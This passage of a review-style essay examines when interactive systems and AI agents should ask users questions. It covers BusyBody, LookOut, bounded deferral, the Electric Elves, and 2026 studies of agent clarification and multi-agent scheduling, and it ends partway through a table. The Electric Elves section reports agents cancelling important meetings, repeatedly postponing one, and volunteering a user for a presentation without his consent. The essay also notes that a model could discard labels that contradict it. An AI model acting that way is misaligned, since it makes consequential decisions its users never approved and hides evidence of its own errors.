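If forgetting a case lowers the expected cost on recent moments from 9 to 7 dollars, forgetting it is worth 2 dollars, and the system moves the case to a cache. If the case becomes useful again, such as at the next launch, the system puts it back. Neither formula subtracts a cost for the label, because the user has already provided it, so recalling a case is cheaper than asking a new question.

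The calculation is also fast, because training the Gaussian process already involves computing what the model would be without each case. The system can therefore calculate the value of forgetting a case without retraining.

Kapoor and Horvitz replayed two weeks of data from a program manager and a developer. The total cost in the table covers both errors and probes. Mistaking a busy user for a free one cost 2 dollars, and the reverse cost 1. Probing a busy user also cost 2 dollars, and probing a free one cost 1.

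| Policy | Manager: probes | Total cost | Accuracy | Developer: probes | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing, with forgetting and recall | 35 | 172 | 68.3% | 12 | 34 | 85.6% |
| Value of probing only | 109 | 316 | 66.2% | 39 | 77 | 89.0% |
| Random | 50 | 354 | 57.8% | 8 | 48 | 78.7% |
| When unsure | 258 | 531 | 63.3% | 55 | 127 | 78.7% |

Forgetting and recall cut the number of probes by more than two thirds for both people. The model became slightly less accurate for the developer, but the saved probes outweighed the extra errors. The accuracies are hard to compare, though, because Kapoor and Horvitz scored each policy only on the moments when it did not probe, and those moments differed between policies.

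Another problem is that the system estimates J from its own probabilities, because it doesn't know the user's true state at most of the recent moments. Removing a label that contradicts the rest can make the model more confident, which lowers J whether or not the predictions improve. A system that follows the formula could therefore discard the labels that show it is wrong. Kapoor and Horvitz don't report how often this happened.

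### The 2008 field study

The rules had so far run only on recorded data. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, tested them on people at work. They recruited 44 Microsoft employees, including developers, researchers, program managers and group managers, and randomly assigned 11 to each of four versions of BusyBody. Three people failed to install it, one had a hardware failure and three didn't hand over their logs, which left 37. The study lasted two weeks, and participants didn't know there were different versions.

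The versions differed in when they sent probes:

- The random version sent four an hour by default, and users could change the rate.
- The uncertainty version sent a probe when the estimated probability of "busy" was between 0.25 and 0.75.
- The decision-theoretic version sent one when the value of probing was positive.
- The dynamic version used the same rule and could also forget and recall cases.

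For the last two, Kapoor and Horvitz assumed that every participant had the same dollar costs as in the replayed data. They set the horizon at 30 minutes. If BusyBody made one prediction a minute, as its buffer's update rate suggests, k was 30. A probe then had to save at least 3.3 cents per prediction to justify even the lower cost of one dollar. The label in the earlier example saves 2 cents per decision, so it would never have been worth requesting.

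| | Random | Uncertainty | Decision-theoretic | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Probes per day | 21.35 | 19.73 | 16.17 | 4.65 |
| Total probes per person | 256.2 | 207.6 | 169.1 | 36.0 |
| Accuracy after two weeks | 65.8% | 62.8% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| Probes answered "busy" | 73.1% | 63.5% | 62.9% | 46.6% |
| Annoyance (1 to 10) | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4.9 |

The best-supported result is that the dynamic version sent significantly fewer probes than each of the other three. The decision-theoretic version without forgetting did not differ significantly from random probing, so the decision-theoretic method alone did not show a clear reduction in probes in groups this small.

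The dynamic version averaged 35.9 probes per person in the first week and 36.0 over both weeks, so the ten people received only one probe among them in the second week. Kapoor and Horvitz credit forgetting and recall, which let the model adapt to a new context without asking a new question. Overconfidence is another possible explanation, because a confident model expects few errors and so assigns little value to another label.

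The other versions were more likely than the dynamic version to probe people when they were busy, but only the difference between the dynamic and random versions was statistically significant. The annoyance result is fragile. Kapoor and Horvitz compared the dynamic group with all other participants combined and got a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

Every participant also received two random validation probes an hour, which looked the same as the others. If people in the random group kept the default rate, their 21 probes a day correspond to a little over five hours of use, and so to about 11 validation probes. With these included, they would have seen about 32 probes a day, and people in the dynamic group about 15. The random group would then have seen roughly twice as many probes as the dynamic group, compared with more than four times as many in the table. This fits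 participants' recollection of 4.6 probes an hour in the random group and 2.2 in the dynamic group.

The assumed costs are also a weakness. One person may find a probe during a busy spell five times as annoying as another does. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2011), in *Using Decision-Theoretic Experience Sampling to Build Personalized Mobile Phone Interruption Models*, found that phone users differ in how much interruptions bother them. Phones learned users' volume preferences more accurately over the long term when they asked at times when the estimated cost of interrupting was low. BusyBody's rule depends on its dollar figures, but nobody in the 2008 study checked them against what its participants would have paid.

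### Whether the models beat a constant guess

In the 2008 study, Kapoor and Horvitz computed accuracy from the validation probes, which tested each model at random moments it had not chosen. This was a fairer test than the one in the 2004 study, which drew training and test cases at random from the same pool. The accuracy reported at any point covers all the validation probes up to then.

They conclude that the dynamic version reached similar accuracy with far fewer probes. They don't report a statistical test of the differences in accuracy between the four versions. With nine or ten people in each group, a gap of a few percentage points could easily come from differences in who was in each group. The random group, for example, had four developers and one program manager, while the decision-theoretic group had two developers and four program managers.

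Kapoor and Horvitz also follow two individuals. The one in the dynamic group ended with 87% accuracy after 18 probes, and the one in the random group ended with 64% after 98. This pair exaggerates the difference between the groups, whose averages were only 4 points apart.

It is unclear whether any of the models was useful, because the paper doesn't give the share of validation probes that people answered "busy". The best available estimate is 73.1%, the share in the random group, whose probes also came at random moments. If the share was similar on the validation probes, a program that always guessed "busy" would have been right about 73% of the time, more often than any of the four versions. This comparison is most reliable for the random group, whose models were right 65.8% of the time, because the 73.1% came from the same nine people. The share could have been lower in the other groups,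 and we can't tell from their own probes because BusyBody chose when to send them.

The assumed costs make the comparison worse for the models. Always guessing "busy" needs no probes and is wrong only when the user is free. Each of those errors costs one dollar, so this approach would cost about 0.27 dollars per prediction. The most accurate version was wrong 29% of the time, which costs at least 0.29 dollars per prediction, and more if any of those errors meant interrupting a busy person.

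BusyBody's probabilities could still have been useful for delivering messages, because that requires finding the quarter of the day when the user is free, and a constant guess can't do that. But Kapoor and Horvitz report only overall accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models found those times. The published figures are good evidence that a cost-aware rule can ask much less often, but weak evidence that the answers were worth the interruptions.

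### What users wanted

After the two weeks, 36 participants completed a survey that asked whether the system would be better if probing were limited to a training phase, for example a few days. Of these, 24 said yes and 11 said no. The dynamic group split five to five, and all nine people in the uncertainty group said yes.

Twenty-two of the 36 participants thought training the system would be worth the effort if it then protected them from interruptions. Agreement didn't consistently fall as the number of probes rose. Eight of the nine people in the uncertainty group agreed, compared with three of the nine in the decision-theoretic group, which had received fewer probes and found them slightly less annoying.

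The preference for a short training phase fits the formula as long as circumstances stay the same. Early labels then inform the most decisions, so a system with a long horizon should ask most of its questions at the start. But if the user changes jobs, for example, a model that has stopped asking can't learn about the new job from the user's answers. A two-week study is too short to show how much that matters.

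A system can avoid asking by collecting labels that take the user no effort, as LookOut did. Priorities, another system from Horvitz's group, treated an email that the user deleted unread as not urgent. BusyBody had no such signal, because nothing a person does on a computer reliably shows whether an interruption would have been welcome. Recalling cached cases also avoids asking, but it helps only if the new circumstances resemble old ones.

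A system needs fresh labels even to decide when to resume asking, because it can't detect a drop in accuracy without checking its predictions against them. The field study used validation probes for this, at two an hour. At one random check a day, BusyBody would need more than three months to collect 100 answers, and a measured accuracy of 70% would still have a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

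## Choosing the moment to ask and how long to wait for a reply

BusyBody decided, moment by moment, whether a probe was worth sending. A system that already has a question for its user can also hold it until a better moment. After asking, it must decide how long to wait for an answer.

### LookOut's delays and time-outs

LookOut waited before offering help, and it based the delay on Horvitz's measurements of how long people spent on a message before scheduling by hand. That time follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve as messages get longer. It rises slowly for short messages, faster for medium ones, and then levels off, perhaps because people recognise an invitation before they reach the end of a long email. His published plot covers messages of up to about 2,500 bytes, or some 400 words, and delays of up to about ten seconds.

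Users could replace the default delay with a fixed one or have LookOut fit a model to their own reading times. Horvitz also describes a more general method in which the utilities change with time, so that one calculation determines both whether and when to offer help.

These data show when people acted, which may be later than when they would have welcomed an offer. Someone who clicked after eight seconds may have decided after five. The data also come only from messages that led to scheduling, so they don't show how long people read messages where an offer would be a nuisance.

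LookOut withdrew an unanswered question after a delay that depended on the probability that the user wanted help. Horvitz doesn't give the function, but presumably a higher probability meant a longer delay. LookOut could safely treat silence as a no, because nobody else was waiting for the answer and the user could still open the calendar by hand.

### Holding a message until the user is free

LookOut's delay did not account for what else the user was doing. Under bounded deferral, a system holds an alert while the user is busy and delivers it as soon as the user is free or a set time limit is reached, whichever comes first. *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) examined how long people would have to wait for their messages under this policy.

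The researchers used logs from 113 colleagues who had written rules for when they counted as busy, based on the program in use and on conversation near the computer. Over three working days, the logs contained 4,803 busy spells averaging 43 seconds. Most ended within a minute or two.

Horvitz and colleagues call these durations an upper bound on the wait, since a message can arrive partway through a spell. That is true of any single spell but not of the average, because more messages arrive during long spells than short ones. If someone has nine busy spells of 10 seconds and one of 110, more than half of the messages that arrive in busy time will fall in the long one. For messages that arrive at random, the average wait is

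(mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean)

The standard deviation was 52 seconds, so the average wait is about 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell but still short for most messages.

A bigger doubt is whether the people logged as free really were. Under rules like those used, a programmer who glances at another program for five seconds might count as free while still thinking about the code.

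The researchers also matched a week of two people's email against the times they were busy. A four-minute limit would have cut the number of alerts reaching them while busy from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to 0 for the other. For the second person, a limit of just over a minute would have eliminated all such alerts for urgent email. These figures were calculated from logs, and neither person experienced the delays. The researchers then added deferral to their email program, Priorities, with a forecast of how many interruptions each setting would allow.

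Suppressing all alerts can lead some people to check for messages more often. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had people turn off email notifications for a week, some checked their email more often and others less. Only about a quarter of notifications had previously led to an immediate switch to the email program. People knew that notifications were distracting but still valued them for keeping them informed. A guaranteed limit on how long alerts are delayed might reduce the urge to check, though this study didn't test one.

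### How long to hold it

Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out the best limit. Let c be the cost of interrupting a busy user, and assume that interrupting a free one costs nothing. Let f(t) be the value lost if the user sees the message after a delay of t, and let λ be the chance per second that a busy user becomes free. If λ is constant, the expected cost of a limit t is

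W(t) = (c + f(t)) × e^(−λt) + ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) × f(s) ds

The part before the plus sign covers a user who is still busy at the limit and bears both the interruption and the full delay. The integral covers a user who becomes free earlier, at time s, and bears only the delay until then. Differentiating gives

W′(t) = e^(−λt) × (f′(t) − λc)

The system should keep waiting while another second of delay would do less harm than λc, where λ is the chance that the user becomes free in that second and c is the harm avoided by not interrupting them while they are busy.

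Suppose an interruption costs one dollar and busy spells last 43 seconds on average. Then λc is about 2.3 cents a second, or 1.40 dollars a minute. Suppose also that a reminder loses no value until the user needs to leave for a meeting, then loses 3 dollars a minute. The system should hold the reminder until the time to leave and then interrupt. But if being late can never cost the user more than 0.50 dollars in total, an interruption costs more than it could save, and the system should wait until the user is free, however long that takes. Achlioptas and Horvitz include this check in their procedure for messages whose value falls along an S-shaped curve.

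If each minute of delay costs the same, the system needs no limit on how long it waits. At 0.50 dollars a minute it should wait for as long as the user is busy, and at 2 dollars it should interrupt at once. A limit between these extremes makes sense only if delay becomes more expensive with time, or if people who have been busy for a while become less likely to stop. The logs provide some evidence for the second condition. If λ, the rate at which busy people become free, were constant, the standard deviation of busy spells would equal the mean, but it was 52 seconds and the mean was 43. Differences between people could also produce this pattern. Achlioptas and Horvitz were working on a version that lets the chance of becoming free change as a busy spell goes on.

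### Breaks between the steps of a task

A system can also time a question by the structure of the user's task. People tend to see an activity as a series of steps made up of smaller steps. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether the breaks between steps are good moments to interrupt. They first had 25 people watch recordings of three computer tasks and note where the steps began and ended. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be breaks that most people agreed on, and that the worst would be in the middle of small steps that people divided up differently.

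Sixteen students then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a short video and finding a publication through a professor's web page. They did each kind of task four times, once without interruption and once each with an interruption at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment and a random moment. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the predicted worst was while the student was typing or selecting text. The interruption was a full-screen window showing the opening paragraph of a news story and three headlines to choose from. An experimenter watched each student's screen from another computer and triggered the window by hand.

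Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher. Students also rated the program 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. (The paper's introduction calls the difference in annoyance a 56% reduction, but going from worst to best it is about 36%.)

The comparison between the best moments and random ones matters more in practice, because a system without a model of the task would interrupt at random. The evidence for a difference between them is weaker. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but only the difference in time pressure was statistically significant. Some of the harm at the worst moments also had little to do with concentration. In the video task, the window covered the clip while it played, and many students turned down the sound to read.

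Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them. The result for return times means little, because the software recorded times only to the nearest second, and typical lags in the later study by Iqbal and Bailey ranged from about half a second to 1.7 seconds.

### An assistant that waited too long

All of these methods choose when to deliver a message, but an agent that asks a question must also plan for getting no answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned this from the Electric Elves, software agents that served their research group at the University of Southern California. Adjustable autonomy means that an agent can pass a decision to a person or another agent, and take it back.

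Each member of the group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. Its most frequent decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The first version learned two decision trees from its user's answers, one to choose an action and one to decide whether to act alone or ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply, so colleagues wasted time in the meeting room waiting for word from a Friday whose user hadn't answered.

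The researchers then had Friday act on its own judgment if the user didn't reply within five minutes. Performance improved, but once the agents ran around the clock, they made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
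- Another agent delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, after another time-out.

When the user didn't reply in time, LookOut did nothing, which was harmless, while Friday acted without an answer, even when the answer mattered most. But Friday had to do something, because other people were waiting.

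### Asking, waiting and taking back control

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes and then decides for itself. The sequence can also include D, a change that gains time, such as postponing a meeting. HDA therefore means that the agent asks, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, and finally decides for itself.

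Let Q_H be the expected value of the user's decision, Q_A that of the agent's, and L(t) the cost to the team of waiting until time t. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t. The value of asking and then taking over at time T is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_H − L(t)) dt + p(no reply by T) × (Q_A − L(T))

Suppose a decision is worth 10 if the user makes it and 4 if the agent, Friday, makes it. Waiting does no harm until the meeting is due to start, and then reduces that value by 2 a minute. Users at their desks took about five minutes on average to reply to Friday, so waiting for a reply after the start would lose 10 on average, more than the 6 gained by having the user decide. Friday should ask early, leave the question open until the start, and then decide for itself.

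Friday might do better to postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. If the delay lowers the value of the outcome by 3, and a user at a desk has a constant chance of replying each minute, the chance of a reply in the extra time is 95%. Postponing is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 − 3 = 6.7, compared with 4 for deciding at once. Users contacted through a handheld device took about an hour on average to reply, so their chance of replying within 15 minutes is 22%. Postponing is then worth about 2.3, so Friday should decide at once.

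If the penalty for waiting were only 1 a minute, Friday should keep waiting for a user at the desk even after 20 minutes of silence, because the expected further wait would still be five minutes. A time-out, like a limit on deferral, is therefore justified only if the penalty per minute rises or a reply becomes less likely. In a real office, 20 minutes of silence usually suggests that the user has left the desk, which is a good reason to stop waiting.

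Scerri and colleagues computed the value of several sequences for Friday, using estimated reply times and a penalty for waiting that rose exponentially. The table shows the results for a small meeting in which the user plays an active part.

| User's location | Agent decides | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
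| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

The losses are enormous because the cost function is exponential, and no real meeting could produce losses that large. The ranking of the strategies is more believable. Asking the user and then taking over did better than deciding alone in all three locations, except that the two tied at 14.6 for a large meeting when the user was away from the department.

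The best sequence of actions depended on the user's location and the meeting, so the new version of Friday planned with a Markov decision process. This model considers possible future situations, such as the user moving or not replying, and finds the best action in each. Friday then made one long postponement instead of many short ones, and asked before cancelling anything important. Users could also set firm rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime.

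Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated the earlier mistakes, and most of their remaining errors were asking a few minutes too early. These results are encouraging, but the users included the researchers themselves, and nobody ran the two versions side by side. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early because they feared their agent would decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

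A simple rule is sometimes enough. Friday's team also held auctions to choose presenters, and the conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the planning code with three lines. Under the new rule, the software left the choice to the team leader for a while, then made it itself at a time that depended on how many bids had come in. In a test on past auctions, the rule closed the bidding within a few hours of when the planner had.

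### Supplying a missing fact partway through

An unanswered question was a problem for Friday because people were waiting in a room. An AI agent that keeps working on a long task can instead build on a wrong assumption before the answer comes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value.

The study used 84 tasks from three benchmarks and removed something from each task's instructions. The missing item could be the goal, an input such as the location of the data, a constraint such as a date range, or background context. The agent couldn't ask questions. It received the missing item in a message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," after taking 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it normally needed with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had full instructions from the start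 or never received the missing item. With up to four models and three attempts at each condition, there were over 6,000 runs.

The table gives the share of task-model combinations in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, so the success rate of a single attempt would be lower.

| Missing fact | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
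| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, coding tasks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Constraint, coding tasks | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Input, coding tasks | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On the tool-use tasks, supplying a missing goal 10% of the way through almost restored full performance, but by 70% the gain was gone. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first or second action. In practice, a system should ask about the goal before starting. The drop from 0.78 to 0.50 reflects a change in only five of the 18 combinations of task and model.

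Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs keep their value until about halfway through a task. On the tool-use tasks, though, most of the gain was gone by 30% of the way through, when success was only 0.03 higher than without the input. They found no point at which supplying an input helped by a statistically significant amount. The coding results fit their conclusion better.

The abstract also claims that clarification of any kind after the midpoint is worse than none, but the paper's results contradict this. The three benchmarks and four kinds of missing fact give 11 combinations with data. When the fact was supplied at 90%, success was higher than without it in six combinations, equal in three and lower in two. At 70%, it was higher in six, equal in one and lower in four. Some of these differences are only a point or two, but the coding tasks show larger gains. There, supplying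 a missing constraint at 90% raised success from 0.56 to 0.68. In the body of the paper, Gulati and colleagues reject the idea that late constraints do harm.

The coding results may overstate how well late answers work. Some coding tasks normally took a single action, so the agent received the fact after that action in all five conditions, and the "90%" answer came no later than the "10%" answer.

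Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by commitment, the fraction of an agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. They write the bound as

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

where C(t) is the commitment at time t. As defined, this can't be quite right. If the first action depends on the goal, C is already 1 and the answer should be worthless, yet on the tool-use tasks a goal supplied after one or two actions was worth almost as much as full instructions. Measuring commitment as a share of the whole task would fit the idea better.

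The amount of wasted work also differed between benchmarks. In tasks set in a simulated company, none of the actions taken before the 10% mark were wasted, because the agent had to open a browser and find the right page whatever the answer. An agent could do this kind of preparation while it waits for a reply. By the 90% mark, about 22% of actions were wasted. On the tool-use tasks, 38% were already wasted by the 10% mark, so an agent there has more reason to stop and wait.

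### How often models ask

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each on the simulated-company tasks and let them ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The instructions warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so the rates could well be lower without that prompt.

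When the models did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time. That is plausible for goals, but they took the best time from results averaged over all three benchmarks. On the simulated-company tasks themselves, supplying a missing goal earlier or later made no reliable difference, probably because the agents usually failed even with full instructions.

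Claude asked less often and later than GPT-5.2 but succeeded in 11% of its sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that Claude's questions were better.

The tested version of GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and later models may ask at very different rates. GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked at the higher reasoning settings in the test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, but that test used short question-answering conversations, so the rates aren't comparable. A simulated user also answered every question in the sessions run by Gulati and colleagues, so the models never had to decide what to do when nobody replied.

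## Sharing one person's attention among several agents

LookOut, BusyBody and Friday did not share their users with other agents. An AI agent in 2026 may share its user with several others, each working on a different task and likely to need an answer at some point. A question from one agent then interrupts the person and also delays the other agents' questions.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured how many people run several agents at once in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They counted agents as running together if their work overlapped for at least 30 seconds. In the week before June 11, 2026, about 64% of people with personal accounts and 67% of those with accounts through an organisation never ran two at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI staff, only 11% kept to one at a time, and 29% had five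 or more running at once at some point in the week.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports a similar pattern among its employees. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person.

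That figure doesn't measure the harm done by waiting. It presumably includes agents that had finished and were waiting for a new task while their user was at lunch. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does harm mainly by delaying its task, and that delay may be serious or trivial, depending on the task.

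### How often Claude Code asks and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports on the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more often on harder tasks, but their rate rose more slowly, and Claude stopped to ask more often than they interrupted it.

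Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Harder tasks take more steps, so even an agent that asked at random steps would ask more often on them.

Experienced users of Claude Code were more likely than new users to let it run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5%, at around 10 sessions, to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks something or is interrupted.) Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving actions one by one to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that experienced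 users may take on harder tasks, and that new users may not have changed the default setting, which asks for approval.

Automatic approval spares someone running several agents from answering many small questions. But to interrupt an agent at the right moment, the person has to be watching it, and nobody can watch five agents closely at once.

Claude classified its own reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns. The most common was offering a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), requesting passwords or access (12%) and getting approval for an action (11%). Only the user can say which approach they prefer, but an agent might find some of the diagnostic information itself.

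The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Suppose each turn ends with the agent needing 30 seconds (an invented figure) of its user's attention. One person can then keep at most (45 + 30) / 30 = 2.5 agents busy, and with three there is always a queue. If the agents worked for 45 minutes at a time, as Claude Code did in its longest turns, the limit would be 91. Turns vary in length, so questions would often coincide with far fewer agents than that.

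### Which question to answer first

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, treat the queue of agents' questions as a scheduling problem. In the simplest case, every agent has run out of other work and needs something only the person can supply, and every answer takes equally long. The person should then answer the question from the most urgent task first. Suppose one task loses 4 for each period of delay, another loses 1, and the person is available half the time. The second answer comes two periods after the first on average, so the extra wait adds a loss of 2 if the person answers the urgent question first and 8 if they answer it second.

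The full model is more complex because agents have other work to do. Wang and colleagues use the example of a manager whose agents each handle one purchase. One agent doesn't know the longest delivery time the manager will accept. That limit may appear in the records of earlier orders. The agent also has to extract prices and work out shipping costs, which it can do without knowing the limit. In each period it can either search the records or continue with this independent work. It can also submit a question to the manager and keep doing either while it waits. If a search finds the answer first, the agent withdraws the question.

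The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. A central controller decides what each agent does and which question the manager answers. It tries to minimise the expected total of four costs:

- w for each period in which a task is unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks
- c for each search
- κ for each question submitted, because the notification interrupts the person
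- η for each answer, because it takes the person's time

An agent that withdraws a question in time therefore avoids η but still incurs κ. Earlier methods usually combined the two into a single penalty for asking.

### Searching before asking

Let p be the probability that the answer is on record, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

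q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ)

The numerator is the probability that the answer is on record, that k searches miss it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail for any reason. If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.21, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.14. The probability falls because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't on record.

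An agent with no other work, whose question is already waiting, should search again while the person is unavailable if

q(k) × (η + w / a) > c

A successful search saves the person's time (η) and an expected wait of 1/a periods at w each. If w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed.

When an agent should first ask depends on κ, the penalty for notifying the person. With the same figures, it should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after six if κ is 60.

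### Why an agent with other work may ask earlier

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can have more reason to ask when it has other work to do, even though it can stay busy while it searches. In the next example, one search shows whether the answer is on record, and the parameters are p = 0.5, w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1 and a = 0.5. The table gives the expected total cost.

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is unavailable |
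|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work sits idle while it waits for an answer, and a search might make the question unnecessary. An agent with other work can do it while the person answers, whereas searching first would postpone it. The agent that still has to calculate shipping costs should therefore ask about the delivery time first and calculate them while it waits.

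The early question pays only because the agent can still search and withdraw it. Without that option, asking at once would cost 4.00.

Asking first saves only 0.05, however, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75. If the notification cost were 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would be better again. An interface that slightly underestimates the cost of interruption could therefore choose wrongly, though it would lose little.

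### Why no fixed ranking works

One way to manage the queue is to score each question by its urgency and the chance that its agent will find the answer alone, then answer the highest-scoring question first. Earlier research on one operator supervising several robots used scores of this kind. Wang and colleagues show that no score computed from each task separately always gives the best order.

In their example, the person is always available and no agent has other work. One search shows whether the answer is on record, and each search or question carries a very small penalty. Task A loses 4 per period and has a 0.75 chance of finding its answer on record. Task B loses 1 per period and has a 0.10 chance. Task C loses 0.5 per period and has no chance.

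| Tasks waiting | Total cost if A goes first | Total cost if B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B, answering A first leaves B waiting another period with probability 0.9, an expected loss of 0.9. Answering B first leaves A waiting another period with probability 0.25, an expected loss of 1.0, so the person should answer A first.

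C always needs an answer, and it has to wait behind any other agent that still needs one. If A goes first, B usually still needs the person, so C usually waits two periods. If B goes first, A's search usually succeeds, so C usually waits only one. The expected loss from waiting is now 1.85 with A first and 1.625 with B first, so B should now go before A. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score based on each task alone can't give the right order in both cases.

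The value of information for a single question has the same limitation, because it doesn't include the delay that answering causes for the other agents.

### The pairwise policy

The controller could find the best plan by considering every possible future, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates it. It first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a person to itself, Vᵢ, and then the lowest cost of each pair sharing one person, Vᵢⱼ. The difference is the price of sharing:

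Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

For the two tasks that lost 4 and 1 per period, making the less urgent one wait adds a loss of 2. The policy estimates the future loss from all the tasks by adding up each task's separate loss and the added loss for every pair. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future loss.

This policy is optimal when at most two tasks lack answers. If no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues have no such general guarantee for cases where searching is still useful, so they tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks, small enough to solve exactly.

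| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Largest excess | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% | |
| Same method without the prices | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

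The large savings of 18–31% are measured against three crude rules. Two of them never search, and the third lets the agent finish its other work before it searches or asks. The second row is a better test of whether coordination matters, and the saving there is only 1.1%. Most of the gain came from each agent independently making sensible choices between searching, working and asking.

Coordination matters more as the number of agents grows. In simulations, the saving over the version without prices rose from 2.3% with 4 tasks to 12.1% with 48. The heaviest users at OpenAI might notice that saving, but most Codex users outside the company would not, because they run only one or two agents at a time.

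### The case study

Wang and colleagues also ran a test in which a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, acted as the agents and a script played the manager. Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that met a delivery limit it had not been told. The researchers ran four policies on ten sets of four purchases in each of four settings, or 640 purchases in all. The table shows the average total cost for a set of four purchases.

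| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
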